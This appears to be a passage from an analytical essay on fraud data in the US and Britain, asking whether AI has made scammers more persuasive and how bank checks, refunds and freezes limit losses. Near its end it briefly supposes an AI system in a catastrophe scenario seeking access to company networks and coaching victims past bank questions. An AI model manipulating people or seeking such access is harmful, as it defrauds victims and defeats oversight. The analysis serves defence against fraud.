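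In 2025 the FTC received about 3 million fraud reports, up from 2.6 million, with losses of $15.9 billion (Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026)). An FTC official told The Spokesman-Review that a sharp increase in losses of $100,000 or more contributed to that total. Scammers' reach has clearly grown too. Reported losses to scams on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020 (the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026)). Over the same period, losses to impostor scams nearly tripled, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*. Social media lets a scammer show an advertisement or a fake profile to a great many people for very little money, whether or not he can hold a conversation.

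### A different pattern in Britain

British banks record authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim makes the bank transfer. The category excludes stolen cards and hacked accounts, so it measures successful persuasion more closely than most crime statistics do. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, gives APP losses of £583 million in 2021, £460 million in 2023 and £576 million in 2025. Losses therefore fell while chatbots were first spreading, and by 2025 were roughly back to their 2021 level.

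APP losses are now rising quickly. They came to £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year before, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). In 2025, the number of cases rose by 7% and the average loss per case rose by 11%, to about £2,300. A "case" here is one account, so a victim who pays from two accounts counts twice.

Romance scams depend heavily on conversation, so they are the best place to look for signs that scammers have become more persuasive. Between 2021 and 2025 the number of British cases nearly doubled, from 3,270 to 6,335, but the average loss fell by about a third, from £9,400 to £6,200. Victims made more payments on average (9.7, up from 7.9), but smaller ones. Banks may have stopped some of the larger transfers, or scammers may have asked for less at a time to avoid notice. Either way, a fall in the average loss is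 not what one would expect if AI had made romance scammers much better at getting money from each victim.

UK Finance warns that banks record a case when someone confirms the fraud, which for investment and romance scams can be years after the first payment. Some losses recorded in 2025 must therefore come from conversations that began before today's models existed, and any effect of the newest AI on long scams will be slow to appear in the data.

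Figures on attempts are rare. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, writes in the UK Finance report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. If attempts and confirmed cases covered the same accounts and the same frauds, a 7% rise in cases would mean that the share of attempts ending in a loss had fallen by about a third. The two figures don't have exactly the same coverage, and better software will flag more attempts. But they suggest that attempts have grown faster than successful scams.

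### Cases that people link to AI

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints across all types of crime in its 2025 report. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. One year of data can't show a trend, but we can compare average losses.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
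|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Tech support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |

Victims lost more money in AI-related cases for some types of fraud and less for others, including romance scams. I would not read much into these differences, because a complaint counts as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI. A victim is more likely to notice a bad fake than a good one. Someone who lost a lot of money may have spent more time working out how it happened. And a complaint about a fake "AI trading" scheme could mention AI even if a person wrote every message.

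The FBI accepts that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved, so its figure of $893 million for AI-enabled fraud is probably much too low. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud. Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures. Multiplying by seven may account for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without knowing that they had been talking to a machine.

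Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, studies scams without relying on victims. Its 2026 report on cryptocurrency crime identified scams whose digital wallets had sent money to sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software. These scams took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for scams without such a link. The figures are the company's estimates, and the difference between them doesn't measure what the tools added. A large syndicate can spend more on software and would have taken more than a small gang anyway. The comparison group also includes scammers who use ordinary chatbots or pay for their tools in some other way. Measuring the effect of the tools would require following the same gangs before and after they bought them, alongside similar gangs that didn't.

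### What scammers ask the models for

AI companies can see what scammers type into their products. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that scam operations had used ChatGPT to translate messages, write replies and invent company profiles. It concluded that criminals were mostly adding AI to methods they already had, which matches what insiders from the scam compounds described. Similarly, Open Banking (2026), which monitors a British system for paying directly from bank accounts, reported that payment firms thought fraud was becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally.

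In August 2025, Anthropic described a case in which AI supplied something closer to persuasive skill. A bot on the messaging service Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, offered several AI models for romance scams and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. A scammer who writes clumsy English could send the bot a victim's message and get back a warm, fluent reply. This is a real help to him, though it may only bring him up to the level of a fluent scammer, like those in the compounds. Neither company's findings include a success rate or cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

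OpenAI estimated in the same report that people also used ChatGPT to identify scams, up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. Each check protects only the person asking, though, and a scammer may use one conversation to write a message for thousands of people. The estimate doesn't cover whether ChatGPT's answers were right or whether people asked before they paid.

Faked voices and faces, like those in the Arup meeting, help scammers without making them better at arguing. Recorded losses from cloned voices are still small. Victims told the FBI they lost just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble. Some of them may have heard a human impostor, and others may have heard a clone without suspecting it.

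The FBI also describes applicants who use faked voices or video in remote job interviews. They generally seem to want access to a company's private network, which an AI system in a catastrophe scenario would also try to get. Few other frauds in the records have such a goal, and dollar losses are a poor measure of the harm from this one.

### Checks on who is being paid

A target who has decided to pay still has to get the money out of the bank. In Britain, the bank compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. This should help most against scams in which the customer means to pay one person and the fraudster diverts the money to another.

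Those scams have declined sharply. Cases in which the caller posed as the police or the victim's bank fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025. Losses fell less, from £137 million to £55.5 million, so the average loss roughly doubled to £9,200. Perhaps the checks stop the quick, careless scams and leave those with a better story or a richer target. In 2025, losses from scams in which victims pay the person they mean to pay, such as the seller of a fake investment, rose 35% to £437 million.

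UK Finance explains the difference by saying that a customer who believes in an investment will probably go ahead whatever the warning says, and that the name check won't flag the payment if the name is the one he expected. These scams also tend to begin with small payments, so later and larger ones look less unusual. This explanation is plausible, but there was no comparison group, and public education and fraudsters' choices changed over the same years. UK Finance also has an interest in showing that banks have done their part, since it wants technology companies to share the cost.

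### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. The sending bank therefore has a strong reason to question a payment before making it, and the receiving bank, which has usually never spoken to the victim, has a reason to check more carefully who opens its accounts. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses the rules covered.

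An independent evaluation for the Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rules, found that the policy had brought net benefits in its first year. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that fraud fell by £73 million. UK Finance reports a 19% rise in APP losses in 2025, but its total also includes transfers abroad and payments above the limit.

The consumer group Which? found sharp increases in two kinds of transfer that the rules don't cover: international transfers and transfers between accounts at the same bank. It took the increases as a sign of how sophisticated AI-driven scams have become. Fraudsters moving to where checks are weakest would also produce these increases, and would explain why they were concentrated in transfers outside the rules. If fraudsters have moved, they now take part of the £73 million by another route.

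The R Street Institute, an American think tank, opposes rules of this kind. It argues that the deception happens on social media and over the phone, long before the bank sees anything, and that liability will push banks towards box-ticking. The first point is true of most scams, but the bank doesn't need to have seen the deception to stop the payment.

### People who step in

The same think tank describes the case of Manny Guerrero, a Vietnam veteran in Las Vegas. A caller told him that he had won $3.5 million and a BMW from Publishers Clearing House, a sweepstakes company he had bought from for years, and that he only had to pay the taxes first. He sent sums such as $22,000, $30,000 and $40,000 until he had lost $180,000. He told nobody because he wanted to surprise his daughters.

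Both daughters' names were on the account, but the credit union didn't alert them. When one daughter asked why, the credit union said the money was her father's to spend. A call to either daughter might have ended the scam, even if Guerrero suspected nothing. American stockbrokers have to ask customers for the name of a trusted contact for this purpose, and they may delay a suspicious payment from an older customer for several weeks while they look into it.

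British bank staff can call the police to the branch under the Banking Protocol. In 2025 they made 12,034 emergency calls, and UK Finance credits the scheme with saving customers £58.8 million, about a tenth of that year's APP fraud losses. In one case, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 came back for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in their van. The staff called the police, who arrested two men. The £58.8 million is an upper estimate, since some customers will have gone home and paid another way, and others might have changed their minds without the police.

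In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up found and contacted 3,780 people who were putting money into fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% of them didn't know it was a scam. One was about to withdraw $750,000 from a pension, and another was about to sell her house. The FBI estimates that it saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each, though it has to guess what they would otherwise have sent. It has to convince people like these that they are being scammed, so a more persuasive scammer could make its job harder. The large share who didn't know also supports the worry that surveys miss the most convincing frauds.

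### Freezing the money afterwards

A bank can sometimes stop a payment after the victim has sent it. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze money in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58%. Most of these cases were reported fast enough to act on, and the amount frozen was only about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. Over half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which can be out of any bank's reach within minutes.

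One of these cases shows how little the victim's state of mind can matter. In March 2025 a person buying a property in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudster posing as the title company, and the FBI had the receiving account frozen. The next month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and asked the sending bank whether the instructions were genuine, and the sending bank recalled the money. The Oregon officials had been completely deceived, but a more convincing email would have made no difference because the receiving bank detected the fraud from the account number.

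Singapore lets the police act earlier. Under a law in force since July 2025, they can order banks to restrict the account of someone who seems about to pay a scammer and won't be talked out of it. An order lasts up to 30 days at first. This power intrudes considerably on people who may turn out to be right about their own money, and the police can use it only if somebody has noticed the scam.

### How a scammer gets the target to help

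Many safeguards still depend on the target, but a check that fraudsters often get past can still reduce the average loss. For example, card companies send a one-time code to the customer's phone, and fraudsters persuade customers to read it out. UK Finance credits such measures with reducing the average loss from remote use of stolen card details from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, although the number of cases more than doubled over the same period.

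Bank staff depend on the customer's answers, so scammers prepare the customer for the conversation. They often predict the bank's warning and explain it away in advance, so that hearing it makes the scammer look well informed. In one version described by UK Finance, the caller poses as a police officer investigating fraud at the customer's own branch and asks for help with an undercover operation. This gives the customer a reason to distrust the person trying to protect her. Charlotte Cowles's callers simply told her not to say what the cash was for.

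Coaching like this depends on persuasion, so a more capable persuader should be better at it. An AI system could stay on the line throughout and suggest an answer to each question the teller asked. Eloquence would help it much less against a rule that holds every first payment to a new account for two days, or against a bank that has already closed the receiving account.

### What an independent check does to a better persuader

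Suppose the target complies with probability *p*, and a check that takes no notice of what the target believes stops the payment with probability *b*. Then

chance that the money is lost = *p* × (1 − *b*)

If a scammer persuades 5% of his targets and the bank stops half of the resulting payments, he gets money from 2.5% of his targets (the numbers here and below are invented). A perfect persuader would get money from 50%. The bank's check halves the takings of both, so perfect persuasion would still increase the takings of a fraudster with many targets twentyfold. But the check would lower a perfect persuader's chance of getting money from one particular person from 100% to 50%.

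That protection weakens if he can keep trying. If he makes three attempts and the bank decides on each one independently, his chance of at least one success rises from 50% to 87.5%. A check is much more useful if one blocked payment leads to a closer look at the next, as happened with the account that received the money from Missouri.

Companies often require a second person to approve large payments, but this helps less when the scammer is likely to persuade that person too. If a scammer can reach two managers and has a 20% chance of persuading each, and their decisions are independent, he persuades both 4% of the time, so the second manager cuts his success rate by four-fifths. A system with a 90% chance of persuading each would persuade both 81% of the time, so the second manager would cut its success rate by only a tenth. A two-day hold that stops half of all bad payments would stop half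 in both cases, provided the scammer can't talk anyone into lifting it.

British cases in which a fraudster posed as a company's chief executive fell from 461 in 2021 to 197 in 2025. Second approvals, the name check and better-trained staff may all have helped, but the figures don't separate their effects. A second manager's decision is rarely independent. He may sign because his colleague already has, and at Arup a meeting of people who seemed to agree reassured the employee.

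Banks can also sometimes get a payment back, whereas nobody can take back a password or a trade secret once an employee has read it out. A company can change the password, but only after someone notices, and by then the intruder may have what he came for. To protect access as well as banks can protect a transfer, the independent check would have to come before the employee could give anything away, such as a required physical key that she can't read out over the phone.
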